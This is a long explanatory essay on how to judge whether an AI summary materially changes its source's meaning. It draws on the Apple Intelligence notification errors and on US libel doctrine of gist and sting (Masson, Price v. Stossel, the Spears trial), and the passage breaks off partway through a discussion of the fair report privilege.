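# When an AI summary or paraphrase materially changes what its source meant

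## What it means for a summary to change its source's meaning

Language models now shorten and reword a lot of what people read, including news stories, emails, text messages and web pages. A *source* is the original text, and a *summary* is any shortened or reworded version of it, including paraphrases. Every summary differs from its source, but it is hard to say which differences change the meaning enough to matter.

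In a well-known case from December 2024, some iPhone users in Britain received an alert under the name of BBC News that began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Police had arrested Mangione over the murder of the American health-insurance executive Brian Thompson, but he had not shot himself, and BBC News had not reported that he had. Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features on the phone, had condensed several BBC notifications into one line. The BBC complained to Apple, while noting that the other two items in the alert, on Syria and on South Korea's president, were accurate. The headline that the software garbled does not seem to be publicly known, and heise online's *False information from Apple Intelligence* calls the original wording unclear. It is easier to see how the error arose in a similar alert from November, which the BBC could not independently verify. That alert read "Netanyahu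 arrested", but the New York Times story behind it reported that the International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest.

Suppose a local paper prints this: "An inspector visited the Harbour Grill on Monday after a neighbour complained about noise. She found nothing wrong. The restaurant closed on Wednesday for a refurbishment planned since spring." A model summarises it as "The Harbour Grill closed two days after an inspector visited in response to a complaint." The source supports every word, yet most readers will conclude that the inspector shut the restaurant down.

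City AM's *Apple to fix AI tools after being accused of ‘misleading’ headlines* quotes a BBC statement saying that Apple's summaries did not reflect the BBC's reporting and in some cases "completely contradict" it. The Mangione alert is a contradiction. A change in meaning is harder to catch when the summary contradicts nothing in its source, as with the restaurant summary.

Apple switched off notification summaries for news and entertainment apps in a January 2025 software update (MacRumors, *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News*, 2025). It brought them back later that year in iOS 26. Users who turn them on for news now see a warning in red that "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines", followed by advice to verify (AppleInsider, *Apple brings back notification summaries for news in iOS 26*). The warning doesn't explain how to tell a change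 of wording from a change of meaning.

### Why "any change is an error" cannot be the standard

The BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reports that when Apple suspended the feature, the press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders said it should not return until there was "zero risk" of inaccurate headlines. That demand depends on what "inaccurate" means. If it means "different from the source", no summary can pass, because summarising involves dropping sentences, merging others, rounding figures and replacing names with descriptions. The summary "Council raises parking fees" leaves out nearly all of a long report on a town budget, but it may be a very good summary for someone who drives to work.

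Insisting on the source's own words would not help either. Suppose a model copied the first sentence of the restaurant story exactly, and then the first five words of the third, "The restaurant closed on Wednesday". Every word would come from the story, but readers would be misled in much the same way as by the paraphrase.

The strict standard also has a mathematical form. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, gives a definition of hallucination (the usual term for a model's fabrications) from an earlier paper. The function *f* gives the one correct output *f(s)* for each input *s*, and *h[i]* is the model after stage *i* of its training. The model hallucinates with respect to *f* if, at every stage *i*, there is at least one input *s* for which *h[i](s) ≠ f(s)*. Every computable model therefore hallucinates with respect to some *f*. The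 proof lists the model's training states and builds an *f* that differs from each on at least one input. Cossio concludes that developers should aim to reduce and manage hallucination, since they cannot eliminate it.

That may be good advice, but the theorem has little bearing on summaries. It proves that some troublesome function exists, not that summarising the news is one. The definition also assumes a single correct output, whereas a news story has many acceptable summaries. To make the definition fit, we would have to replace "differs from the correct output" with "falls outside the set of acceptable outputs", and then decide what belongs in that set, which is the original problem.

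The lack of a standard for what counts as a change in meaning affects even casual claims about progress. In 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new*, Ryan Christoffel recalls about one inaccurate summary a week under the old system and none since the feature returned. This is one user's memory, and it may well reflect a real improvement. But a reader who noticed only contradictions would also report no errors if the summaries changed the meaning in other ways.

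### Faithfulness and factuality

Researchers who study model errors distinguish two meanings of "accurate". *Faithfulness* means that a summary agrees with its source, whether or not the source is true, while *factuality* means that a statement agrees with the facts, whatever the source says. Cossio makes the same distinction, between adherence to the input and absolute correctness.

A summary can be faithful to its source without being factually correct, and the reverse is also possible, as a slightly altered version of one of Cossio's examples shows. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. If an article misprints the year as 2018, a summary that repeats "2018" is faithful but not factual, while one that says "2019", because the model picked up the right date in training, is factual but not faithful. A summary saying that the agency rejected the vaccine,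 which is the error in Cossio's own version, is neither. Which of the first two is better depends on what the reader wants. Someone who wants to know about the vaccine is better off with 2019, but someone checking the article for mistakes needs to see 2018, and the model's silent correction hides the error.

The Mangione alert failed on both counts, which is partly why nobody disputed that it was wrong. The restaurant summary is harder to judge. Each sentence agrees with its source and with the facts, assuming the paper got them right. But the two definitions don't specify what "agreement" means. It could be between the words of the two texts, or between what the same reader would understand from each. On the second view, the restaurant summary contains a *material change*, an alteration that gives the reader a different understanding from the one the original would have given.

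### What libel law requires

Courts have long worked with the second view, mostly in defamation cases. Defamation is the civil wrong of harming someone's reputation with a false statement. Written defamation is called libel and spoken defamation is called slander, though that division is fading. The American Law Institute, whose Restatements set out US common law as rules, is merging the two in a new draft. The ALI Adviser's *Why Unify Libel and Slander* explains that this is because digital communication has made the distinction untenable.

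Under the older Restatement, which Yale Law Tech (2021) reproduces, a defamation claim requires a false and defamatory statement about another person, publication to a third party without a legal privilege to publish, and fault of at least negligence. In some cases the plaintiff must also show a specific loss. A statement is defamatory if it tends to lower the community's opinion of a person or discourage others from dealing with them. It must be a factual claim that a court could check, not an opinion. Public figures must prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or showed reckless disregard for whether it was, a higher standard of fault that American lawyers call "actual malice".

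The Mangione alert fits part of that list. It made a false, checkable statement of fact about a named man, and it reached third parties on their phones. Harm to his reputation is more doubtful, because a report that a man has shot himself does not obviously lower anyone's opinion of him, especially when he already faces a murder charge. The BBC's reputation was arguably at greater risk, since the false story appeared under its name. Fault is even less clear. The law measures it by the publisher's state of mind, and Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* points out that the law presumes a human speaker. So an error that everybody recognised as gross might not have been libel, for reasons unrelated to whether the meaning changed.

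The only part of libel law that is useful for judging summaries is therefore how courts decide whether a statement is false. Lyrissa Lidsky, one of the two scholars drafting the new Restatement, says in The ALI Adviser's *Project Spotlight* that the statement must be "materially false". The American Law Institute's 2026 *Torts* draft, which members approved subject to amendments, uses the same phrase in the title of its section on falsity.

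The word "materially" is there because courts could neither treat every error as a falsehood nor always accept literal accuracy as a defence. Reporters compress and reword, so a plaintiff can nearly always find some slip. If any slip made a report false, a newspaper that put a theft at $500 when the thief took $480 would have no defence of truth. Defendants can often point to literal accuracy, but if that always sufficed, the owner of the Harbour Grill would have no legal answer to a sentence that was driving customers away. The 2026 draft covers this problem, defamation by implication, in a separate section. To excuse trivial errors and still catch false impressions, courts asked how a *reasonable reader*, an ordinary, attentive person, would understand the text. The US Supreme Court did so in *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), a dispute over altered quotations, because it could think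 of no other way to distinguish tidying-up from real change.

### Three ways of judging the same summary

A court compares the impression the published words leave on the reader with the impression the truth would have left. If the statement's *gist* (the main point) or *sting* (the part that damages a reputation) is right, the statement counts as substantially true despite minor errors.

A *faithfulness metric* is a program that scores how well a source supports a summary. Many such programs check for *entailment*, which means that anyone who accepts the source must also accept the summary. This test does not take readers' impressions into account.

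A *human rater* reads the summary beside its source and labels it faithful or unfaithful, often one sentence at a time. Researchers use these labels to compare models and check the metrics. A label's meaning depends heavily on the rater's instructions. A rater told to look only for unsupported claims will probably pass the restaurant summary, while one told to look for misleading impressions probably won't.

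These methods can disagree in either direction. The restaurant story entails its summary, so a metric that works as intended should give the summary full marks, while a court asking about the reader's impression would have reason to object. With "Netanyahu arrested", the positions could reverse. The metric should flag the line because a warrant does not entail an arrest. A court concerned with the sting might be more lenient, since both versions make much the same damaging claim, that an international court wants the prime minister to answer criminal charges. Yet anyone who read the alert as news was badly misled about what had happened that day.

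### What a workable criterion would have to do

The question is whether the court's test for falsity can serve as a criterion for AI summaries, and where it does worse than entailment metrics or human labels. A workable criterion should be applicable to new cases, lead different judges to the same answer, and flag the errors that matter.

The first condition rules out lists of known mistakes. If Apple had forbidden its model to turn "arrest warrant" into "arrested", the rule would not have helped in the restaurant case.

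Agreement between judges matters more for summaries than it does in court. A trial's verdict stands even if another jury would have decided differently. A developer checking a hundred thousand summaries has no such final verdict, so if two careful judges disagree on a third of them, the resulting error rate means very little. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) considers a related choice in proposing standards of truthfulness for AI systems. It rejects a standard based on damage, because tracing a statement's consequences is slow and expensive and because that standard misses people who never find out they were deceived. It favors judging what the system said. The court's question about falsity falls somewhere between these two standards. It concerns an effect on a reader, but the reader is hypothetical, so nobody has to find out what actual readers believed or did.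 The drawback is that each judge has to imagine that reader, and different judges may imagine different readers.

Counting changed words is repeatable and works on any text, but it is a useless criterion because it treats losing "not" as a smaller change than losing a subordinate clause. *The Gist of It*, a 2026 law article on sports reporting by McCann and Chavez-Salinas, makes a similar criticism of the legal test. It discusses a former University of Alabama student-athlete who sued the New York Times for wrongly placing him at the scene of a fatal shooting. The newspaper's defence is that its report was correct in essence. McCann and Chavez-Salinas argue that getting the gist right is not enough when the error makes a person look more culpable.

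Courts in libel cases are concerned with harm to the person in the story, because that person is the one suing. People who rely on summaries have other things at stake. If a model changes "one tablet every twelve hours" to "one tablet every two hours", the error harms nobody's reputation, but it is highly material. Anyone judging summaries would have to consider what the reader understands, as the courts do, but also apply that test to errors that defame no one.

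## The legal test of gist or sting

American courts usually take their test for falsity from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991). The case is useful for discussing summaries because more than 40 hours of interviews were on tape, so the judges could compare what a man had said with the words a journalist attributed to him in print.

The man was Jeffrey Masson, a psychoanalyst who became projects director of the Sigmund Freud Archives in 1980. He grew disillusioned with Freudian psychology, presented his own theories in a lecture in New Haven in 1981, and lost his job soon afterwards. Janet Malcolm interviewed him for The New Yorker, which published her article in two parts in December 1983. It came out as a book the following year. Much of the article consists of long quotations from Masson that make him look vain and self-destructive. He sued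 for libel. The tapes turned out to contain nearly the same words as some of the quotations he complained about, and those passages dropped out of the case, leaving six.

As a public figure, Masson had to prove that Malcolm had published falsehoods knowingly or recklessly. To decide whether she had known the quotations were false, the Court first had to decide what makes an altered quotation false. It applied the older rule of substantial truth, under which a statement is false only if it has a "different effect on the mind of the reader" from the one the truth would have had. A deliberately altered quotation therefore counts as false only if the alteration materially changes its meaning.

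As a procedure, the test has three steps:

1. Work out what a reasonable reader would take from the published words, including their tone and anything they imply.
2. Work out what the same reader would have taken from the true words.
3. Ask whether the two understandings differ materially. In libel, that means in a way that bears on the person's reputation.

The opinion does not say how large a difference has to be. The best guide is how the justices handled the six passages.

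### The six passages

The lower courts had thrown the case out before trial, so the Supreme Court asked only whether a reasonable jury could find a material difference. Malcolm said some of the quotations came from unrecorded conversations, for which she had typed notes. Masson denied it, and at that stage the Court had to assume he was right, so it treated the tapes as the record of what he had said.

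Malcolm quoted Masson as saying that Kurt Eissler, who headed the archives, and Anna Freud liked him well enough in private, but that he was "like an intellectual gigolo", someone you enjoy but don't take out in public. On the tape, he instead said they saw him as "a private asset but a public liability", and that he was "much too junior" for important analysts to be caught dead with. The two versions describe much the same treatment, but the Court read "intellectual gigolo" as suggesting someone who gives up intellectual integrity for money or some other gain. Being too junior doesn't suggest that, so a jury could find the difference material.

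Another passage concerned Maresfield Gardens, the house where Masson had hoped to live after Anna Freud's death. In print, he says he would have made it a center of scholarship but also "a place of sex, women, fun". In the closest passage on the tape, he talked about Freud's annotated books and called the library priceless. Earlier in the interview, he had laughed that he and a London analyst were going to have great parties at the house and "pass women on to each other". The Court called this a closer question and left it for a jury, because the remark about women may not have referred to the house. A summariser could easily make the same change by merging two remarks from different parts of a conversation.

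The Court found only one alteration immaterial, and it concerned Masson's name. Malcolm had him say that he made Moussaieff his middle name in 1975 because "it sounded better". On tape, he gave a much longer explanation. His grandfather had changed the family name from Moussaieff to Masson in France to hide that he was Jewish. Masson took the old name back because he "just liked it" and because it was a return to his roots. His wife objected that nobody could pronounce or spell it, and it ended up as a middle name. The Court held that Malcolm had conveyed the gist, which was that Masson had taken the abandoned family name as his middle name.

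The Court could identify the gist only because it knew what the comparison was for. In a libel case the ruling is easy to accept, since neither reason for choosing a name would harm a man's reputation. It would be harder to accept if the interview were being summarised for a family history, where the grandfather's reason for hiding the name might be the most important thing on the tape.

The Court ruled against Malcolm on the other three passages. One concerned a lecture in New Haven in which Masson had called psychoanalysis sterile. Malcolm quoted him as saying that he tacked the remark on at the last minute, that it was "totally gratuitous", and that "I don't know why I put it in". On the tape, he conceded that it was possibly a gratuitously offensive way to end a paper, but when Malcolm asked why he had put it in, he said that it was true and he really believed it. The quotation kept his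 concession but reversed what he said about his reason, and the Court thought it conceivable that this could injure a scholar's reputation.

Malcolm also quoted Masson predicting that once his book came out, other analysts would want him back and would call him, after Freud, "the greatest analyst who ever lived". Only the last sentence of the passage, "Analysis stands or falls with me now", is on the tapes, and Masson added that this had to do with his discoveries and not with him. He said instead that no analyst in the country would have a word to say for the book, and that he stood alone. The Court found that the tapes contained neither the substance of the quotation nor its "arrogant and unprofessional tone", so tone was part of the meaning that a quotation had to preserve.

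Malcolm changed the last passage almost entirely by cutting. Masson was describing how Eissler had pressed him to keep quiet about his dismissal. In the book, Eissler says that silence is "the honorable thing to do", and Masson comments that "he had the wrong man". On the tape, before Masson makes that comment, Eissler adds that Masson would save face and might even get his job back in a few years if he humbly accepted the decision. His comment on the tape is partly a rejection of that offer, but the cut makes him seem to say that he is the wrong man to do the honorable thing. The Court held that the cut was material.

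### Why the Court rejected a stricter rule and a looser one

Masson proposed a rule that would have made this test unnecessary. A writer could correct grammar and syntax, but any other knowing change to words inside quotation marks would prove falsity. Malcolm had claimed to meet roughly that standard in a letter to the New York Times Book Review, where she wrote that Masson had said everything she quoted "almost word for word". The "almost" referred to corrections of syntax.

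The Court gave practical reasons for rejecting the strict rule. Reporters who work from notes have to reconstruct what people said, knowing that some of the words will be their own. Even with a recording, turning speech into print means adding punctuation and cutting rambling sentences. If a speaker says one name when he plainly means another, a journalist who corrects it changes the words but keeps the meaning. An exact quotation can also distort the meaning if it is taken out of context. The Court knew no way to tell tidying-up from real change except by meaning, so applying the strict rule would require the same judgement it was supposed to replace. Finally, libel law compensates people for damage to their reputations, and changing the wording without changing the meaning does not cause such damage.

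The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that had ruled for Malcolm, went too far the other way by protecting an altered quotation if it was a "rational interpretation" of what the speaker had said. The phrase came from two earlier Supreme Court cases, *Time v. Pape*, about a magazine's account of a government report, and *Bose*, about a magazine reviewer's description of how a pair of loudspeakers sounded. In both, the writer had to interpret something ambiguous, and the Court did not want to punish an understandable misreading.

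The Court treated quotations differently because readers take quotation marks to mean that the writer has not interpreted the speaker's words. If a rational interpretation were enough to justify a quotation, journalists could attribute to people words they never said. Readers could not tell the speaker's words from the writer's, and public figures would become warier of giving interviews.

A made-up quotation can also harm the person quoted, either by attributing a false fact to them, such as a confession to a crime, or by suggesting a bad character trait. The Court's example of the second was John Lennon's remark that the Beatles were more popular than Jesus. If a reporter had invented it, Lennon could have had a claim whether or not the comparison was accurate, because appearing to have said it would have harmed him. People also tend to believe damaging claims about someone more readily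 when that person seems to have made them.

The Court still judged quotations by what a reasonable reader would understand, and it accepted that readers sometimes don't take quotation marks to mean a speaker's exact words. A California court had earlier ruled against a man who sued over a conversation that a television reviewer had obviously imagined. Readers might also not expect exact words from a book with a note that its conversations are reconstructed from memory. Malcolm's readers had no such warning, and The New Yorker had a reputation for scrupulous accuracy.

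A writer who paraphrases promises less than one who quotes. If Malcolm had written in her own voice that the senior analysts enjoyed Masson's company but found him an embarrassment, she would have given a fair account of the tape, and nobody would have taken the wording for his. If the tape had been ambiguous, she would also have had more latitude to interpret it. But the latitude in *Pape* and *Bose* came from the difficulty of interpreting the source, and most of what Masson said on the tapes was clear. When the source is clear, the ordinary test of gist still applies to a paraphrase, and it is not enough that a rational person could defend the writer's reading.

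### How far judges disagreed

Judges considering the same tapes and printed pages disagreed about how many of the six passages should go to a jury. The trial judge thought none should, because each was substantially true or a rational interpretation, and the "wrong man" passage was a matter of editorial judgement that courts should leave alone. The Ninth Circuit agreed, with one judge dissenting. Seven Supreme Court justices then sent five of the six to a jury. The other two, Byron White and Antonin Scalia, would not have dismissed the claim over any of the six for lack of a knowing falsehood.

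Much of that spread comes from the judges using different rules, so it is weak evidence about whether people applying the same rule would agree. The lower courts allowed rational interpretations, and White did not think a change in meaning was necessary. On the name change, every judge who applied some version of substantial truth seems to have reached the same answer. But the disagreement over "intellectual gigolo" was about meaning. The Ninth Circuit found that Malcolm had not altered the substance of what Masson said about himself, whereas the Supreme Court thought a jury could find that she had changed his description of himself from a junior colleague to a man who sold his integrity.

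White objected that the majority had made a simple question difficult. A writer who puts words in quotation marks asserts that a person said them. If Malcolm knew that Masson had not said the words, she knew that the assertion was false. Under the majority's rule, he wrote, a reporter "may lie a little, but not too much". He called the test less manageable than the traditional approach and said that it gave judges a jury's job by having them measure the change in meaning themselves. In his view, judges should ask only whether reasonable jurors could find a misquotation libelous.

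He also answered the worry about reporters who work from notes by saying they could leave out the quotation marks when they weren't sure.

White's complaint about judges and juries has little force for the five passages that the Court sent to trial, because there the majority asked what a jury could find. It has more force for "it sounded better", where the justices compared the two versions and settled the matter themselves. His charge that the test is hard to manage is more serious, but his alternative depends on a requirement specific to libel, that the words harm someone's reputation. If Malcolm had falsely quoted Masson as saying that he wore contact lenses, or that his parents had spoiled him when he had blamed only his mother, White would have dismissed the case because the words did him no harm. Someone checking the summary of a medical leaflet has no such requirement to filter out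 trivial errors, so White's rule would leave them treating every changed word as a falsehood.

The juries did not settle the matter either. In 1993, the first jury decided that two of the five remaining quotations were libelous but could not agree on damages. In 1994, a second jury found two of the quotations false and one of those defamatory, but it also found that Malcolm had not acted recklessly, so Masson lost. The second jury therefore did not find falsity in three passages where the Supreme Court had thought a material difference was possible. Its decision on those three may have had nothing to do with gist, because the jurors, unlike the justices, were free to believe that Masson had said things to Malcolm when the tape recorder was off.

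*Neely v. Wilson*, which the Texas Supreme Court decided in 2013, is a clearer case of judges disagreeing about what an audience would understand. The state medical board had disciplined Byron Neely, a neurosurgeon, for prescribing medication to himself. An Austin television station broadcast an investigation that reported the discipline together with his drug use and malpractice suits by his patients. The lower courts ruled for the station. A majority of the Texas Supreme Court thought an ordinary viewer could conclude that the board had disciplined Neely for something worse, operating on patients while taking dangerous drugs, and sent the case back for trial. The dissenting justices thought the broadcast reported the substance of the board's action accurately.

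The judges in *Neely* had the same broadcast and disciplinary order in front of them, but they disagreed at the first step of the procedure, before any comparison, about what a viewer would understand the words to mean. The restaurant summary, which put an inspector's visit next to a closure, could lead to the same disagreement, because some readers would think the visit caused the closure while others would see only two events in order.

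### Why the sting can be right when the statement is wrong

The "gist" and "sting" of a statement can differ, although courts often treat them as the same. In some cases, a statement about a person is plainly false but its sting is still accurate.

*Bustos v. A & E Television Networks*, a 2011 decision of the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit, is the standard example. A cable programme had presented Jerry Lee Bustos, a federal prisoner, as a member of the Aryan Brotherhood, a white supremacist prison gang. He was not a member, but he had conspired with members to smuggle drugs into the prison. The court ruled for the broadcaster because an ordinary viewer who learned the truth would not have thought significantly better of him.

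A reviewer checking that statement against the source would have marked it wrong, since working with a gang does not entail belonging to it. The difference would also matter a great deal to some audiences, such as a prison officer deciding where to house Bustos, or the other prisoners. The court's ruling makes sense in libel, where the test is whether the error lowered his standing with ordinary people by more than the truth would have, but it is a poor guide to whether the programme accurately reported what had happened.

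*Jackson v. Mayweather* (2017) shows how much can depend on which details a court treats as important. The boxer Floyd Mayweather Jr. said in a radio interview that his former girlfriend, the model Shantel Jackson, had had plastic surgery on her face and several other parts of her body. Jackson tacitly conceded some of the operations but not all. As McCann and Chavez-Salinas recount, the California Court of Appeal called Mayweather's account exaggerated but "in substance, truthful". Jackson had not explained how his account affected listeners differently from an accurate list of her operations.

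The court added that surgery on the face might well matter more to a model's reputation than surgery elsewhere, but the plaintiff had not argued this in her pleadings, so it did not help her. A libel court can rely on the plaintiff to point out which detail is damaging, whereas a developer checking a batch of summaries has to notice without that help when one item on a list matters more than the others.

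The sting also depends on what else the audience has learned about the person. In *Masson*, the Ninth Circuit had said that "intellectual gigolo" could add little to the harm done by the other bombastic things Masson had undoubtedly said. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that the most bombastic statements were the ones he denied making. It held that the Constitution does not require courts to discount harm in this way, although states may choose to. This would be a strange rule for summaries, because it would allow more errors about a person when the rest of the text was more unflattering.

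### Two recent cases and a critique

The closest recent parallel to an ordinary summarising error is *Taylor v. ESPN*, which Virginia DeMarchi, a federal magistrate judge in California, decided in March 2026. Stanford University had commissioned two workplace investigations involving its football coach, Troy Taylor. ESPN reported on them in four articles, and Stanford fired him after the first three. Taylor complained that ESPN had blended the two investigations. He said the articles stated that both had begun because several employees accused him of hostile and aggressive behavior. He said that this was untrue of the first investigation, and that it had made no findings about how he treated his co-workers.

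DeMarchi dismissed the complaint. As McCann and Chavez-Salinas describe the ruling, she accepted that ESPN had made mistakes. The word "bully" did not appear in the first investigation's findings, so ESPN was wrong to write that "investigations", in the plural, had found bullying. But the first investigation did refer to "super aggressive" conduct and to an alleged attempt to silence a staff member. She took the same view of a headline that used the plural "reports". No precedent required the press to describe each investigation separately.

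The result is defensible as a matter of sting, because the accusation against Taylor was the same whether one report made it or two. It is more troubling as a standard for summaries, because two investigations that independently reach a conclusion are better evidence than one, and a reader deciding how far to believe the accusation needs to know how many there were. McCann and Chavez-Salinas note that the judge was not persuaded even by the argument that more reports might make readers more inclined to believe the charge. Summaries routinely merge sources, and under this ruling they can overstate how well those sources corroborate each other without being false.

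The other case is Kai Spears's suit against the New York Times. In March 2023, the newspaper reported that Spears, an Alabama basketball player, had been in a teammate's car when gunfire hit it during the shooting two months earlier. Spears was actually on his way back to his dorm. The reporter had relied on one anonymous source, who confused him with the team's manager.

The newspaper admitted the error but argued that Spears had been close to the events. He had been with the driver, Brandon Miller, for much of the evening and until minutes before Miller brought a gun to another teammate. He also saw the bullet holes afterwards. According to the sports-media site Awful Announcing, the Times also argued that some readers might have seen Spears as a potential victim, since the bullets had missed him.

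Reason's *Alabama Basketball Player's Libel Lawsuit Against New York Times* quotes the two judges who dealt with those arguments in turn. In 2023, Judge Coogler agreed that the statement that Spears was in a car struck by bullets did not seem defamatory when read alone. But Alabama law requires a court to read the whole article, which could lead an ordinary reader to conclude that Spears was "somehow complicit". In May 2026, Judge Annemarie Carney Axon said Spears had to show that the statements were "false in all material respects" and held that he had enough evidence for a jury. Spears had not known that a teammate had asked Miller for the gun, that the gun was in Miller's car, or where Miller was going.

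The two sides used different facts in the second step of the test. The Times compared its story with an account in which Spears spent the evening beside the driver, while Axon compared it with one in which Spears knew nothing about the gun. Both accounts were accurate, but the story looks much more misleading when compared with the second. The test has no rule for how much of the truth to include in the comparison, so a judge can change the outcome by choosing a longer or shorter version.

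An eight-person jury found for Spears on August 20, 2026, after a nine-day trial, and awarded him $9.25 million, according to the Associated Press' *Jury says New York Times defamed Ala. basketball player* (2026). Axon later cut the award to $4.75 million because she considered the punitive damages too high. Columbia Journalism Review's *How the New York Times lost a defamation trial* reports that the newspaper took 79 days to correct the story and had not lost a defamation trial in an American court for more than fifty years. The Times called the story an honest mistake and said it was reviewing its legal options.

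Honesty is not a complete defence when the plaintiff is a private person. Kennedy (2026) points out in *Public figures, private figures and why the difference matters* that Alabama requires such plaintiffs to prove only negligence, and that a jury might find it negligent to rely on one anonymous source. Masson had to prove much more about Malcolm's state of mind. The different outcomes of the two cases are therefore weak evidence of which error changed the meaning more.

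Writing before the Spears verdict, McCann and Chavez-Salinas feared that the gist test would excuse errors like this one. They argue that readers have one more reason to distrust the press when a newspaper can publish a damaging falsehood without liability because the overall story is right. They do not think later corrections make up for the error, because many people who see the first version never see the correction, and first impressions tend to last. They would still excuse technical slips, but not errors that materially worsen a person's reputation or apparent culpability.

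Most of this is already the law. Under the Supreme Court's test, an error counts as a false statement if it makes someone look significantly worse than the truth would. McCann and Chavez-Salinas acknowledge this in their summary of the cases, so they mainly object to how leniently some judges apply the test. The verdict weakens their concern about the Spears story in particular, though the plaintiff needed three years of litigation and a trial to get it.

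They go further than existing law by saying that a story that gets a person's legal status wrong is not substantially true. If courts treated this as a fixed rule, they would no longer have to ask how much worse the error made someone look, and "Netanyahu arrested" would fail automatically. Judges would probably agree more often about such cases than they did about "intellectual gigolo". But the rule would not help with the errors in *Taylor*, which were about how many investigations had reached the same finding, not about anyone's legal status.

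## Whether to compare the summary with the source or with the facts

To decide whether a statement is substantially true, courts in libel cases usually compare it with the facts, but when the publisher has attributed the statement to someone, they compare it with that person's words. The Tenth Circuit compared the programme about Jerry Lee Bustos with what he had done in prison. The Supreme Court compared Janet Malcolm's quotations of Masson with the tapes, and did not consider whether he really was an "intellectual gigolo".

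The choice is easy to overlook when both comparisons give the same answer. In a case about a television preacher, they gave opposite answers.

### A sermon broadcast as a boast

In March 2007, the ABC programme 20/20 ran a report on wealthy preachers and what they do with donations. The correspondent, John Stossel, said that one of them, Frederick Price, "boasts", and the programme cut to a clip of Price preaching. Price said, "I live in a 25-room mansion", and listed a $6 million yacht, a private jet, a helicopter and seven luxury cars.

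Price had said every word of this, but he was speaking as an imaginary man who owned all these things and was spiritually unfulfilled. ABC apologised on air that May for using the quotation out of context, and Price sued for defamation.

Price was also rich. He preached the "prosperity gospel", which emphasises God's financial generosity to believers, and he advertised his own wealth. He had a $4.6 million house, a Rolls-Royce and an $8,500 watch, and he travelled in his church's Gulfstream jet. The trial judge compared these possessions with the ones in the clip and found the clip substantially true. The judge also rejected Price's complaint that the clip made him look boastful, because Price had talked publicly about his wealth on other occasions.

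The match was loose, since the evidence the appeal court listed included no yacht or helicopter. Still, the ruling makes some sense if the question is whether the error made Price look worse than the truth would have, because a viewer who learned how he really lived might not have thought much better of him.

The Ninth Circuit reversed the decision in 2010. Judge Mary Schroeder's opinion in *Price v. Stossel* explains that the trial judge should have compared what the clip conveyed with what Price's words meant in the sermon, because ABC had presented the clip as a quotation. The trial judge had instead followed *Vogel v. Felice*, a California case about a website that called a political candidate a "Dead Beat Dad" who owed his wife and children thousands. The website's owner was making that accusation himself, so the California court compared it with the facts that the candidate admitted.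 Price is talking about himself in the clip but about someone else in the sermon, so the Ninth Circuit held that the change in meaning was material.

Schroeder relied on the Lennon example in *Masson*, which illustrates that a person can be harmed just by appearing to have said something. Price's wealth did not show that he had bragged about it in this sermon. She thought the point from *Masson* was especially relevant to television, where viewers see and hear the person say the words.

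ABC asked the court to reconsider and to take into account Price's many public statements that matched the clip. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, ABC argued that *Masson* required a comparison with the tapes because Malcolm denied misquoting anyone, but that it did not forbid courts to look at other evidence as well. The court refused the request.

ABC's argument is somewhat persuasive about Price's reputation. If he often talked about his wealth, the clip may have left viewers with a fair idea of him. But the argument does not help anyone who wants to know what the sermon was about, because his remarks on other occasions do not change what he said in it.

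The court held only that Price would probably be able to prove the clip false, and expressed no view on whether he could prove intent or damage. Up to then ABC had contested only falsity, so it did not have to hand over evidence about its intent.

### Why this is the faithfulness question

Suppose a model summarised a transcript of the sermon as "Price describes his mansion, his yacht and his private jet." To judge whether the summary is faithful, a checker would do what the Ninth Circuit did and compare it with the sermon, not with Price's actual wealth.

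*Averaging Bias* (2026), a paper on how people label summaries as faithful or unfaithful, includes a prompt for a language model that acts as a "strict faithfulness evaluator". The model receives only a source document and one sentence from a summary, and must mark the sentence unfaithful if it makes any factual claim that the document does not directly support or trivially entail. If the source were Price's sermon, the sentence "Price is a wealthy man" should fail, although it is true.

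A court and this evaluator would still differ in some ways. The evaluator's prompt limits it to factual content, whereas the Supreme Court counted the arrogant tone of one of Malcolm's quotations as part of its meaning. The evaluator must also resolve doubts against the summary, but in a case like Price's the plaintiff has to prove falsity, so doubts favour the publisher.

With either method, the checker also needs enough of the source. A checker who had only the lines ABC broadcast would have found nothing wrong with the clip, because it reproduced them exactly.

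### The fair report privilege

*Price* concerned a quotation, but American libel law also has a rule for people who condense what others have said. It is an exception to a much harsher rule in the Restatement, which the Media Law Resource Center's *The Neutral Reportage Doctrine* describes as treating anyone who repeats a defamatory statement as if they had made it themselves. In the article's hypothetical example, a news outlet breaks the harsher rule by quoting a former presidential adviser's accusation against the president's lawyer, even though it prints the lawyer's denials and notes that it has not verified the claim. Without exceptions, reporters could hardly cover arrests or trials.

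The exception is called the fair report privilege. Section 611 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts applies it to reports of official actions and proceedings, and of public meetings on matters of public concern. The privilege protects a defamatory report only if it is "accurate and complete" or "a fair abridgement" of what it reports. An abridgement is a summary, so this is the closest libel law comes to a rule about summarising.

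A comment on the section explains that the report must be fair as well as accurate because someone can edit an account so that everything left in it is accurate but the whole is misleading. The report need not be exhaustive, but nothing may be "omitted or misplaced in such a manner as to convey an erroneous impression". The Digital Media Law Project's *Fair Report Privilege* gives the example of a witness who testifies that she saw the defendant rob a store, then says half an hour later that she did not really see it. A report that quoted only the first statement would probably lose the privilege.

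Neither the section nor this comment settles what "accurate" means when the official is wrong. A federal appeals court addressed that question in *Yohe v. Nugent* (Torruella, 2003), a Massachusetts case. One evening in May 1997, Harry Yohe's wife told police in Townsend that he was threatening suicide, had been drinking since the previous day and was armed with two AK-47 rifles. Thirty police vehicles went to the house, but Yohe had already left. Officers arrested him later that night at Fort Devens, the army base where he was stationed. Two hospitals examined him and soon discharged him, apparently because they found no sign of drunkenness or suicidal thoughts, though the court called the record less than clear.

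Two local newspapers reported the arrest without naming Yohe. Their reporters relied entirely on the police chief, William May, and described a drunk and suicidal man. Yohe sued the newspapers. He did not dispute that they had reported May's statements accurately, but he argued that the statements were wrong and that the reporters would have discovered this if they had investigated.

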